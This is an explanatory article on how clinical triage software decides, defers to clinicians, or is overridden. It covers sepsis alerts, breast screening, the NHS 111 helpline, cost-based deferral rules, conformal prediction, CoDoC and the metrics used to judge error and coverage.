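# Auditing deferral and override in clinical triage systems

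## Triage, safe defaults and overrides

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or risk to decide who sees a clinician, which clinician they see, and how soon. Nurses triage patients arriving at an emergency department, and screening programmes triage when they select a few women out of thousands for further examination. Triage does not extend to diagnosis. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes triage in general practice as directing people to self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment or the emergency department, depending on their symptoms, their risk and the capacity of the service.

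Software now does part of triage, sometimes using fixed questions and sometimes using a model trained on past records. Many of these systems hand some cases to a person or fall back on a cautious rule, and in a few hospitals a second algorithm can change the first one's decision.

### Three examples

Under standard double reading in breast screening, two radiologists look at each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they find something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software sorted examinations for reading by either one radiologist or two.

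Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. At two emergency departments in San Diego, a model called COMPOSER computes a sepsis risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the patient's record. No alert appears unless the score is high enough, in which case the nurse sees the alert and decides whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports about 235 alerts a month.

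The last example is England's NHS 111 helpline, which takes more than 50,000 calls a day. The call handlers have no clinical training and follow a program called NHS Pathways, which orders its questions from life-threatening problems to milder ones (RCGP, *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*). According to *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025), about a quarter of calls go straight to emergency care. About half go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the patient back and triages the case again.

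### Measuring the sorting

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Measuring either requires a standard for how urgent the case really was, and studies use different ones. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study from Brazil, compares the nurse's rating on arrival with the physician's rating at the end of the visit. Other studies use a second clinician's opinion or whether the patient was later admitted to hospital. The choice matters a good deal when comparing error rates. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews four studies of such tools, in which under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest figure came from a study that counted only missed urgent cases with a potential for harm.

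If the rating comes down to yes or no (refer or don't, alert or don't), four measures describe it:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the disease whom the system leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value**, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who do have the disease.
- **False omission rate** is the share of patients cleared as negative who in fact have the disease.

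Sensitivity and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both concern missed cases. Sensitivity depends on missed cases as a share of everyone who is ill, while the false omission rate is missed cases as a share of everyone the system cleared.

The helpline shows the trade-off between these measures, since its call handlers missed fewer patients than its clinicians but raised many more false alarms. Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 calls that both a call handler and a clinician had assessed. Of the patients who went to an emergency department within a day, the handlers had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians 80.4%. But about 21% of callers whom handlers rated as needing care within two hours attended an emergency department, compared with 46% of those to whom clinicians gave the same rating. Attendance is a rough measure of need, because some people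 go on the helpline's advice, and hospitals discharged over two-thirds of those who went.

### Decision, deferral, default, override

An algorithm or a person makes a first decision about each case, or the system defers the case to a clinician or another test. The system typically defers because the case's score falls near a cut-off or because the patient looks unlike those in its training data. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides itself.

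The default is the action that follows when no person or algorithm decides otherwise. A conservative default errs towards more care, such as referring the patient or treating the case as urgent. When a system defers a decision to someone who never makes it, the default determines what happens to the patient. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. That label triggers no alarm, so the default is to carry on without one. A screening programme that recalled every woman whose images its software could not interpret would defer in the same way but with the opposite default.

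An override is a later decision that changes the course of a case. An upward override moves the case towards more care than the first decision gave it. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used an upward override for mammograms. Only human readers could recall a woman, and they first reached their usual decision without seeing the software's output. If they decided against recall but the software recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammograms again with the suspicious regions marked.

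A downward override moves a case towards less care than the first decision or the default gave it. These overrides are common at the helpline. In earlier work by the same group, cited by Sexton and colleagues, the helpline's clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls they reviewed and raised it for about 12%.

Algorithms can override in both directions too. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER in which a score above 0.75 still sets off the alarm. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, and a further calculation ranks the diagnoses that might explain them. The alarm then sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. The older version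 had a single cut-off at 0.6, so the new one can cancel an alarm for a patient who scores 0.7 and add one for a patient who scores 0.55. On stored records, precision rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell from 72.9% to 72.1%.

The direction of an override also affects how easily anyone can discover that it was wrong. A mistaken upward override leads to an examination that finds nothing, and the record shows this. After a mistaken downward override, the patient may not be examined, in which case the error is found only if the patient returns or someone looks for it.

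### When a default is safe

Referring everyone is a safe way to avoid misses, but it harms other patients. *Risk of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients*, a study of emergency triage, describes the harm of over-triage as indirect but equal to that of under-triage, because staff spend limited time on milder cases while sicker patients wait. In breast screening, recalling every woman would mean thousands of needless examinations, some involving needles. If every ward patient triggered an alert, nurses would soon learn to ignore alerts.

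The tolerable rate of over-triage therefore varies with the setting, and experts disagree even within one field. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. For disasters, *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* also accepts 5% under-triage, but up to 50% over-triage. Neither over-triage figure would make sense for mammograms, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

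Silence, the opposite default, is safe only if usual care would catch the case anyway. In one trial on hospital wards, silence seems to have been less safe than electronic sepsis screening, even though nurses and doctors were already watching the patients and there was reason to hope they would catch such cases. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switched to screening in random order. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with screening than without it.

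A caller whom the helpline advises to stay at home has less protection, because nobody is monitoring them and the safeguard is that they may ring again. A woman with a clear mammogram waits for the next screening round unless she notices a symptom first. A cancer diagnosed before that round counts as an interval cancer.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients contact a service, 50 of them are emergencies, and the default refers everyone. The service then adds a second algorithm that can only make downward overrides. This algorithm releases 600 patients, 2 of whom are emergencies.

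| | Default: refer all | After the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred | 50 | 48 |
| Other patients referred | 950 | 352 |
| Emergencies released | 0 | 2 |
| Other patients released | 0 | 598 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 96% |
| Specificity | 0% | 62.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 5% | 12% |
| False omission rate | undefined (no one released) | 0.33% |

An auditor needs to know both what share of released patients were emergencies and what share of emergencies were released. A supplier could truthfully advertise that only one released patient in 300 was an emergency, even though a critic would be correct that the service now sends away 4% of emergencies when it used to refer them all.

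The false omission rate is low partly because emergencies are rare. If the service had released 600 patients at random, about 30 of them (5%) would have been emergencies, so the algorithm does better than chance. But if only 5 of the 1,000 patients were emergencies, releasing 600 at random would send away about 3 of them. The false omission rate would then be 0.5%, which looks excellent even though sensitivity would be only 40%.

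In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) traced 40,261 adults who called the NHS 111 helpline in the Yorkshire region with suspected infection during the first wave. The service advised 24,335 of them to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, and 310 of this group died or needed organ support within 30 days, a false omission rate of 1.3%. Among all callers, 1,200 died or needed organ support, so the service had flagged only 74.2% of them as urgent (its sensitivity). Picking the same number of non-urgent callers at random would have missed roughly 725 of the 1,200, so the triage was much better than chance. Some of the patients it missed may have been only mildly ill when they called, but judging each patient by the last call before they died or needed organ support raised sensitivity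 only to 77.3%.

These figures are not enough to determine whether the second algorithm in the example is a good idea; that requires following up on patients' outcomes. If the clinic can see 400 patients a day, the old default left 50 emergencies somewhere in a queue of 1,000, and its perfect sensitivity didn't measure how long they waited. Releasing 600 people might save some of the 48 emergency patients who remain, but it might also kill the two who are sent home.

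### What would count as better

For a patient, a better outcome means a lower chance of dying or of a serious complication such as organ failure. In screening it also means fewer interval cancers, and in every setting it means less harm from unnecessary tests and treatments. Detection rates, the precision of alerts and staff workload matter because they may affect these outcomes. According to *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, a patient benefits only if the test finds the right cases, the finding changes what clinicians do, and the changed treatment works. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out that a 99% accurate test may do no good where no effective treatment exists.

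The MASAI trial measured several of these links. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the software-supported arm found 29% more cancers (6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women) and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Neither result shows by itself that women were better off. Time saved helps patients only if it goes into their care, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led only to treatment and worry. Interval cancers are a more demanding test, because they fall if screening catches tumours that would otherwise have surfaced later. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that the software was not worse by more than 20%. It did not establish that the software reduces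 interval cancers, though that remains quite possible. Measuring an effect on deaths would take many more years of follow-up.

Because sepsis can kill quickly, studies of it can measure patient outcomes as well as workflow within weeks. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 patients in which a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first four weeks also rose from 22.5 to 24.1, a change that a patient would notice.

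Boussina and colleagues measured deaths directly. After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model of the earlier trend had predicted. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed in the meantime. The study also excluded patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, and who could be harmed by unnecessary antibiotics. The trial by Arabi and colleagues gives a reason to count such harms. It recorded fewer deaths, but also more emergency calls for patients in collapse, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotics.

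## How a system chooses which cases to defer

A system that can defer may clear a patient, flag them, or leave the case to someone else. Chow derived the classic rule for choosing among these options in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The rule assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and to deferral, then picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

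### The cost rule

Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a deferral. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 100p for clearing, 5(1 − p) for flagging, and 1 for deferring, regardless of p.

| Probability of disease | Clear | Flag | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Clear |
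| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Flag |

Clearing a patient is better than deferring when 100p is less than 1, so the system clears patients with p below 0.01. Flagging is better than deferring when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, so it flags patients with p above 0.80. It defers everyone in between. The sepsis alert with cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.75 has the same three zones, but it sends patients in the middle zone to a second algorithm.

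The deferral zone is lopsided because a miss is counted as twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Clearing a patient with a 10% chance of disease carries an expected loss of 10, even though disease is unlikely. Many systems measure uncertainty as the distance from p = 0.5, which is right only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

Without deferral, the best rule would flag every patient with p above 0.048, the point at which clearing and flagging have the same expected loss, 4.76. If the expected loss from a deferral were higher than that, the system should never defer. If the clinic is busy and the loss from a deferral rises from 1 to 3, the deferral zone shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.40. The right cut-offs therefore depend on staffing as well as on the disease. A risk–coverage curve plots the trade-off between coverage and errors as the cut-offs move.

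### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule treats p as the true probability of disease. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 3% chance of disease, about 3% turn out to have it. Suppose a badly calibrated model gives 0.5% to 1,000 patients, of whom 30 are ill. The rule clears them all, for a loss of 3,000, when deferring them all would have meant a loss of 1,000. The model was off by only 2.5 percentage points, and the same error at p = 0.5 would not have changed the decision. Calibration is also hardest to check at low probabilities, because even a perfectly calibrated group of 1,000 patients at 0.5% contains only about five cases.

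Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) prove in *ConfTriage* that average calibration error limits how far a deferral rule can fall short of the best possible one. In their system, a language model reads a written description of a lung nodule and states how confident it is that the nodule is cancerous. A correction fitted to cases with known labels turns that confidence into a probability, and cases close to 0.5 go to a specialised image model, not to a clinician. On a public dataset, the language model handled 76.5% of cases itself. The proof is useful, but a small average error can still have a high cost if misses do. With the costs above, an average error of one percentage point could cost nearly 1 per patient if it fell on patients near the lower cut-off, which is about the cost of deferring everyone.

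Bad calibration can make deferral harmful. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* tested models that classify clinical conditions and found that letting them abstain could substantially worsen their performance, even when they scored well on standard accuracy measures. The models were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about conditions that were rare in the data, so deferring the uncertain cases removed correct answers and kept the mistakes.

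### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Instead of a single label, it gives each patient a set of plausible labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. The developers set aside some patients with known diagnoses, say 999, whom they did not use in training. These patients form the calibration set.
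2. Each of them gets a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A confident mistake scores close to 1.
3. The developers sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every label with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

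A patient with a 5% probability of disease gets the set "no disease", and one with a 95% probability gets "disease". A patient with a 40% probability gets both labels. A triage system can act on the sets with a single label and defer the rest. In *I don't know*, Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025) used the records of 560,486 past visits to build a conformal model for emergency triage that predicts where each patient will go next.

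The guarantee is that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. As *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* explains, the only assumption is that the data are exchangeable: the new patient might as well have been any one of the calibration patients. If so, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, and has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900. (Papers on the method call the share of sets containing the true label "coverage", which is unrelated to the share of cases a system decides itself.)

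This guarantee is an average over all patients, so a system can meet it while missing everyone who is ill. If 5% of patients are ill, a system that labels everyone healthy includes the true label 95% of the time, which exceeds the 90% target. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on ill and healthy patients, but a 95% guarantee for ill patients then requires at least 19 of them in the calibration set, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. In breast screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, finding 99 cases would require screening roughly 10,000 women or more.

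The guarantee also does not apply to the cases that the system decides itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get both labels. Their prediction sets cannot be wrong, so all 100 permitted errors can fall on the other 500 patients, and the system would be wrong about 20% of the cases it decides. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a method that handles the two groups separately. It limits the error rate among patients on whom the system acts, for instance to 5%. For deferred patients, whose cases are harder than average, it recalibrates using only the calibration cases that the same rule would have deferred.

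The guarantee fails when new patients differ from the calibration patients, because exchangeability no longer holds. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* set a target of 90% and reached 90.4% on familiar data, but only 84.2% on an outside dataset. The system deferred more cases on the outside dataset, keeping 11.5% instead of 32%, but its accuracy on the cases it kept still fell from 97.9% to 93.0%. The gap was larger in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of cancer subtypes. It tested four versions of the method with a target of 95%, and none exceeded about 85% on patients from another cohort, though some included a correction for the change in patients.

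A system can also meet its overall target while falling short for one group of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) found that standard conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target across patients from many hospitals but only 82% in a subgroup with few missing measurements. Since hospitals differ in what they measure, a new hospital may have many more such patients.

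Conformal methods can also detect unfamiliar patients, which is how COMPOSER decides whom to label "indeterminate".

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule is also weak because it assigns the same penalty to every deferral. The actual loss from deferring a case includes the clinician's own mistakes, and clinicians find some cases much harder than others.

For a patient with p = 0.05, clearing might have an expected loss of 5 and flagging an expected loss of 4.75. If the clinician's time adds a loss of 1 and the clinician wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, the best option depends on how often the clinician misses ill patients of this kind. At a miss rate of 20%, deferral has a total expected loss of about 2.5 and is the best option. At 70%, the total is about 5, and the system should flag the patient without consulting the clinician.

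Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate the clinician's likely error as well as the model's. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). For each case, the system estimates the expected error of every available decision-maker, adds a penalty for consulting them, and picks the one with the lowest total. So it might hand over a case where the model is 90% likely to be right if a clinician is 99% likely to be right, and keep a case that is difficult for both.

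The standard way of training such a system adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and gives more weight to options with lower penalties. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best choices. But Montreuil and colleagues point out that this result does not show how efficiently the training uses data, which matters in medicine because records of ill patients are scarce.

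The method also needs past cases in which a clinician gave an opinion. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) explain in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that developers often assume a constant penalty for deferring when such cases are missing. The system then learns only where the model is unreliable, which is the same weakness as in Chow's rule.

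Liu and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each diagnosis and fed their predictions and measures of their uncertainty into another network that could diagnose or defer. They scored the results with F1, which combines sensitivity and precision. To reach an F1 of 0.96 for fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients, while a version without the uncertainty measures deferred 69%.

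Their results also showed that deferring only the patients on whom the networks disagree can miss many errors. When the task was to detect other chronic illnesses from hospital records, the networks all agreed on 86% of patients and were often wrong about them. Deferring every case of disagreement raised F1 only from 0.70 to 0.73. The full system reached 0.82 but had to defer 49% of patients. No clinician diagnosed the deferred patients in any of these tests, and the overall scores assume that a clinician would have diagnosed every one of them correctly.

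### CoDoC

CoDoC, which a team mostly from Google and DeepMind published in 2023, decides which cases to defer when a hospital can't modify its diagnostic software. It doesn't use the images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) lists the three things CoDoC needs from each past case for training: the diagnostic AI's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinician's interpretation, and whether the patient had the disease. Once trained, it uses only the score to either accept the AI's answer or send the case through the normal clinical workflow without the AI.

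*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, describes how CoDoC chooses which cases to defer to clinicians. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how the AI's scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, and among those the clinicians diagnosed correctly and incorrectly. It combines these estimates into an "advantage function", which gives how much better the clinicians do than the AI at each possible score. A setting chosen in advance determines the weight of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC defers when the advantage is positive. In practice, it usually accepts the AI's result when the score is very low or very high and defers when the score is in the middle.

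CoDoC smooths its estimates before it chooses a pair of cut-offs. A simpler method would try many pairs and keep the one that worked best on past cases, but with few cases, many pairs do equally well and there is no good way to choose among them. Smoothing settles the choice, and in the tests it helped when there was little data to learn from and made almost no difference when there was plenty.

The largest test used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The results were compared with the decisions human readers had made at the time. A smaller American test used 7,074 examinations.

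| Test | CoDoC: sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% / 96.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% |
| UK, deferring to double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% / 95.1% | 67.6% / 96.1% |
| UK, deferring to the first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% / 96.5% | 62.7% / 92.8% |
| US, deferring to a single reader | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% |

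In the first row, CoDoC matched double reading on cancers found and raised fewer false alarms, while the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. That is a strong result for stored data. The abstract gives the fall in false alarms as 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%. Dvijotham and Cemgil write in their announcement that CoDoC did this without missing any true positives, which is true only in the sense that its total matched the human readers' total. Both CoDoC and double reading missed nearly a third of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, and they may have missed different ones.

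Dvijotham and colleagues make the bolder claim that CoDoC with a single reader (third row) is more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was slightly higher than that of double reading (96.5% against 96.1%), but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. The study's statistical tests allowed a drop of up to five points before a result counted as worse, but a screening programme might set a stricter limit.

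The American test involved only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the radiologists seem to have missed one each. The AI from the UK test was less accurate in a separate test at an American screening centre, where the patients were new to it. CoDoC learned a new deferral rule from local cases and beat both the AI and the radiologists while cutting human readings by 55%. This suggests that a deferral rule can partly make up for a model's lower accuracy on new patients, as long as the hospital has local cases with known outcomes to train the rule on.

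The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide whether to order a laboratory test for each person, using AI scores from five commercial products. For three of the products, deferring some X-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity. A radiologist read roughly one X-ray in three or four.

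Deferral did not help with the other two products. To check whether a better rule would have helped, the team allowed up to ten separate deferral zones and fitted them directly to the test data, which is normally not a valid test. Even then, deferral improved almost nothing. Those two products were much better than the radiologists, and their scores did not identify the cases in which the radiologists would have been right and the AI wrong. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

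All of these results come from stored data. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that readers would perform on deferred cases as they had in ordinary practice, and they call for prospective studies to confirm the benefits. That assumption could well be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians in which an AI that sometimes abstained changed the pattern of their mistakes.

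*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later paper that discusses CoDoC, applies the same idea to grading liver scarring. It reports that its system cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% on its test sets. This result again concerns accuracy and projected workload. Wilson (2025) found comparatively few prospective studies of combined human and machine decisions in healthcare, and neither the CoDoC preprint nor its announcement reports one.

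### Learned deferral against simple thresholds

A simpler alternative to learned deferral is to measure the model's uncertainty and defer every case where it exceeds a threshold. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared the two approaches in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye.

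Researchers tested two learned deferral methods, including Liu and colleagues', and five measures of uncertainty. The simplest measure was how close the model's output came to 0.5. The others were based on how much ten predictions for the same image differed, with the predictions produced by training several networks or randomly varying one. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more.

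Both learned methods worked well at first, but one got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of images, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. Liu's method had learned a shortcut, mostly deferring images that showed glaucoma whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Three of the five uncertainty measures worked as they should, but a fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, made accuracy fall steadily.

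Neither the learned methods nor the uncertainty measures gave good control over how many cases were deferred. In the learned methods, a slight change to the cost of deferral could change the deferral rate enormously, and some rates were almost impossible to obtain. The uncertainty measures were mostly overconfident, so their scores bunched up near zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer every image. For one measure, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A clinic with enough staff to read 20% of images can't safely use a setting if a minor adjustment might cause the system to defer all of them.

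Wundram and Baumgartner added blur or random noise to images to test how the deferral methods handle unfamiliar ones. Blur did little harm. With noise, Liu's method consistently deferred images that the model had classified correctly, and only two of the uncertainty measures still worked as expected. One of these, SWAG, which samples many slightly different versions of a trained network, gave the best results overall.

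The study also tested the models on photographs from a camera that did not appear in the training data. No model classified these acceptably, so deferral was not tested on them. But this is when a clinic most needs a system to defer. A good rule would have sent nearly all of those photographs to a person, and it would have been useful to learn whether any of the seven methods would have done so.

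The comparison favours uncertainty thresholds, but it is only weak evidence against learning to defer in general. The main advantage of learning to defer is that it can account for where clinicians make mistakes. The experiment could not measure this advantage, because neither learned method received clinicians' readings and the scores covered only the images that the system kept. The models were also weak. Before any deferral, the best recognised 70.5% of glaucoma images and the worst 39%.

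### Putting a higher price on under-triage

Emergency departments sort patients into several levels of urgency, so the seriousness of a mistake can depend on its size as well as its direction. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a prediction for each level it is off, and in its main version the penalty per level is three times as large for under-triage as for over-triage.

One triage model makes one prediction from vital signs and other recorded data and another from a short description of the patient's complaint. It estimates how reliable each source is, for instance by counting missing measurements, and checks whether the two predictions agree. It combines the reliability estimates and the level of agreement into a confidence score, and the system defers any patient whose score falls below a threshold. During training, the model learns to give low confidence to predictions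 with a high expected penalty, and another term in the training objective keeps it from deferring too many patients.

Qiang and colleagues tested the model on stored records from two sets of emergency visits, the larger containing 418,100. On that set, changing the penalty ratio had these effects when the model rated every patient:

| Cost of under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
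|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 reduces under-triage by 3.4 points and increases over-triage by 2.5 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 reduces under-triage by only another 1.6 points and increases over-triage by another 3.4. The choice among these ratios can't be purely technical, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does in a particular department.

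Deferral made a larger difference than the penalties. When the system deferred the fifth of patients whose ratings it was least confident in, under-triage among the rest was 4.7%, compared with 9.6% when it rated everyone. With a simpler rule, which deferred the patients with the highest expected penalty, the rate was 5.1%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the more elaborate confidence score.

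Under-triage here means a less urgent rating than the one in the record. If the recorded rating was too low, the model was scored as correct for repeating it. Nobody assessed the deferred patients, who in a real department would be waiting for a nurse while the system sorted everyone else.

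## How deferral is measured

Researchers commonly report results on deferral as an error rate at a given coverage, as Qiang and colleagues did for CRS-Triage.

### The risk–coverage curve

A system's selective risk is its error rate among the cases it decides itself. A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010).

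Suppose a system and a group of clinicians each assess the same 1,000 patients. The evaluators rank the patients by the system's confidence and split them into five groups of 200. From the most confident group to the least, the system makes 2, 4, 10, 24 and 60 errors, and the clinicians make 8, 10, 12, 20 and 40. If the system keeps the patients it is most confident about and defers the rest, the results are:

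| Coverage | System's errors on kept cases | Selective risk | Clinicians' errors on deferred cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 40 | 80 |
| 60% | 16 | 2.7% | 60 | 76 |
| 40% | 6 | 1.5% | 72 | 78 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 82 | 84 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | 90 | 90 |

Selective risk falls at every step as coverage shrinks, so by that measure the best system is one that decides almost nothing. It is also unfair to compare selective risk with the clinicians' error rate on all patients. At 40% coverage, the system gets 1.5% of its cases wrong, which is one-sixth of the clinicians' 9% error rate on all patients. But on the same 400 patients, the clinicians make 18 errors, or 4.5%. Deferral also raises the clinicians' error rate from 9% to 12%, even though their answers haven't changed, because they now see only the 600 harder patients.

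Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor*, reports accuracy of about 96% on all 1,112 test brain scans, rising to 98% when the system deferred the most uncertain 5%. That is about 43 errors overall and 21 on the scans it kept, so roughly half the errors were among the 56 deferred scans. The uncertainty ranking is useful, but no radiologist read those 56 scans. If radiologists got as many of them wrong as the network did, deferring them would not reduce the total number of errors.

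Selective risk can also rise as a system defers more. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that it will rise at some point if any band of cases has better results than all the cases ranked above it in confidence. This happens, for example, when a system is right on 95% of its most confident cases and 98% of the next group. In Doku's tests on film ratings, a confidence measure based on the amount of data available produced as many of these reversals as deferring at random, because tastes had changed since the data were collected. Doku recommends checking for reversals on data kept out of training before switching a system on.

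Some studies summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Among 1,000 patients, an error on one of the ten with the highest confidence adds ten percentage points to selective risk when the system keeps only those ten, but 0.1 points when it keeps all 1,000. They propose generalized risk, which divides by all patients at every coverage, so the same error adds 0.1 points in both cases. The area under the new curve is the average risk that the system keeps a case and gets it wrong. Using this area instead substantially changed the ranking of confidence measures on five of six datasets.

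Generalized risk is a fairer way to compare confidence measures, but it still drops to zero for a system that defers everyone.

### Counting the clinicians' errors

A hospital needs the error rate of the whole pathway:

joint error = (system's errors on kept cases + clinicians' errors on deferred cases) ÷ all patients

In the example, joint error falls from 10% at full coverage to 7.6% at 60%, then rises to 9% as the clinicians take over the remaining patients. At 60% coverage, the pathway makes 24 fewer errors than the system alone and 14 fewer than the clinicians alone. Deferring more than 40% of patients increases errors because the system is more accurate than the clinicians on the additional cases.

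In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues propose plotting joint error against coverage, with a second curve for F1. They tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination, and tissue samples gave the true diagnosis. The joint pathway did better than either the doctors or the software alone. On images from scanners absent from the training data, its F1 was about 4% higher than that of either, and it needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

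The best coverage, meaning the share of cases the software decided, was 60% for one version and 95% for another. The second version would have looked poor by several standard measures, including the area under the risk–coverage curve, yet it worked best with the doctors. Both percentages come from the test patients themselves, and the main test had only 278 patients, so a hospital choosing a threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Konuk and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen at familiar hospitals may not suit a new one.

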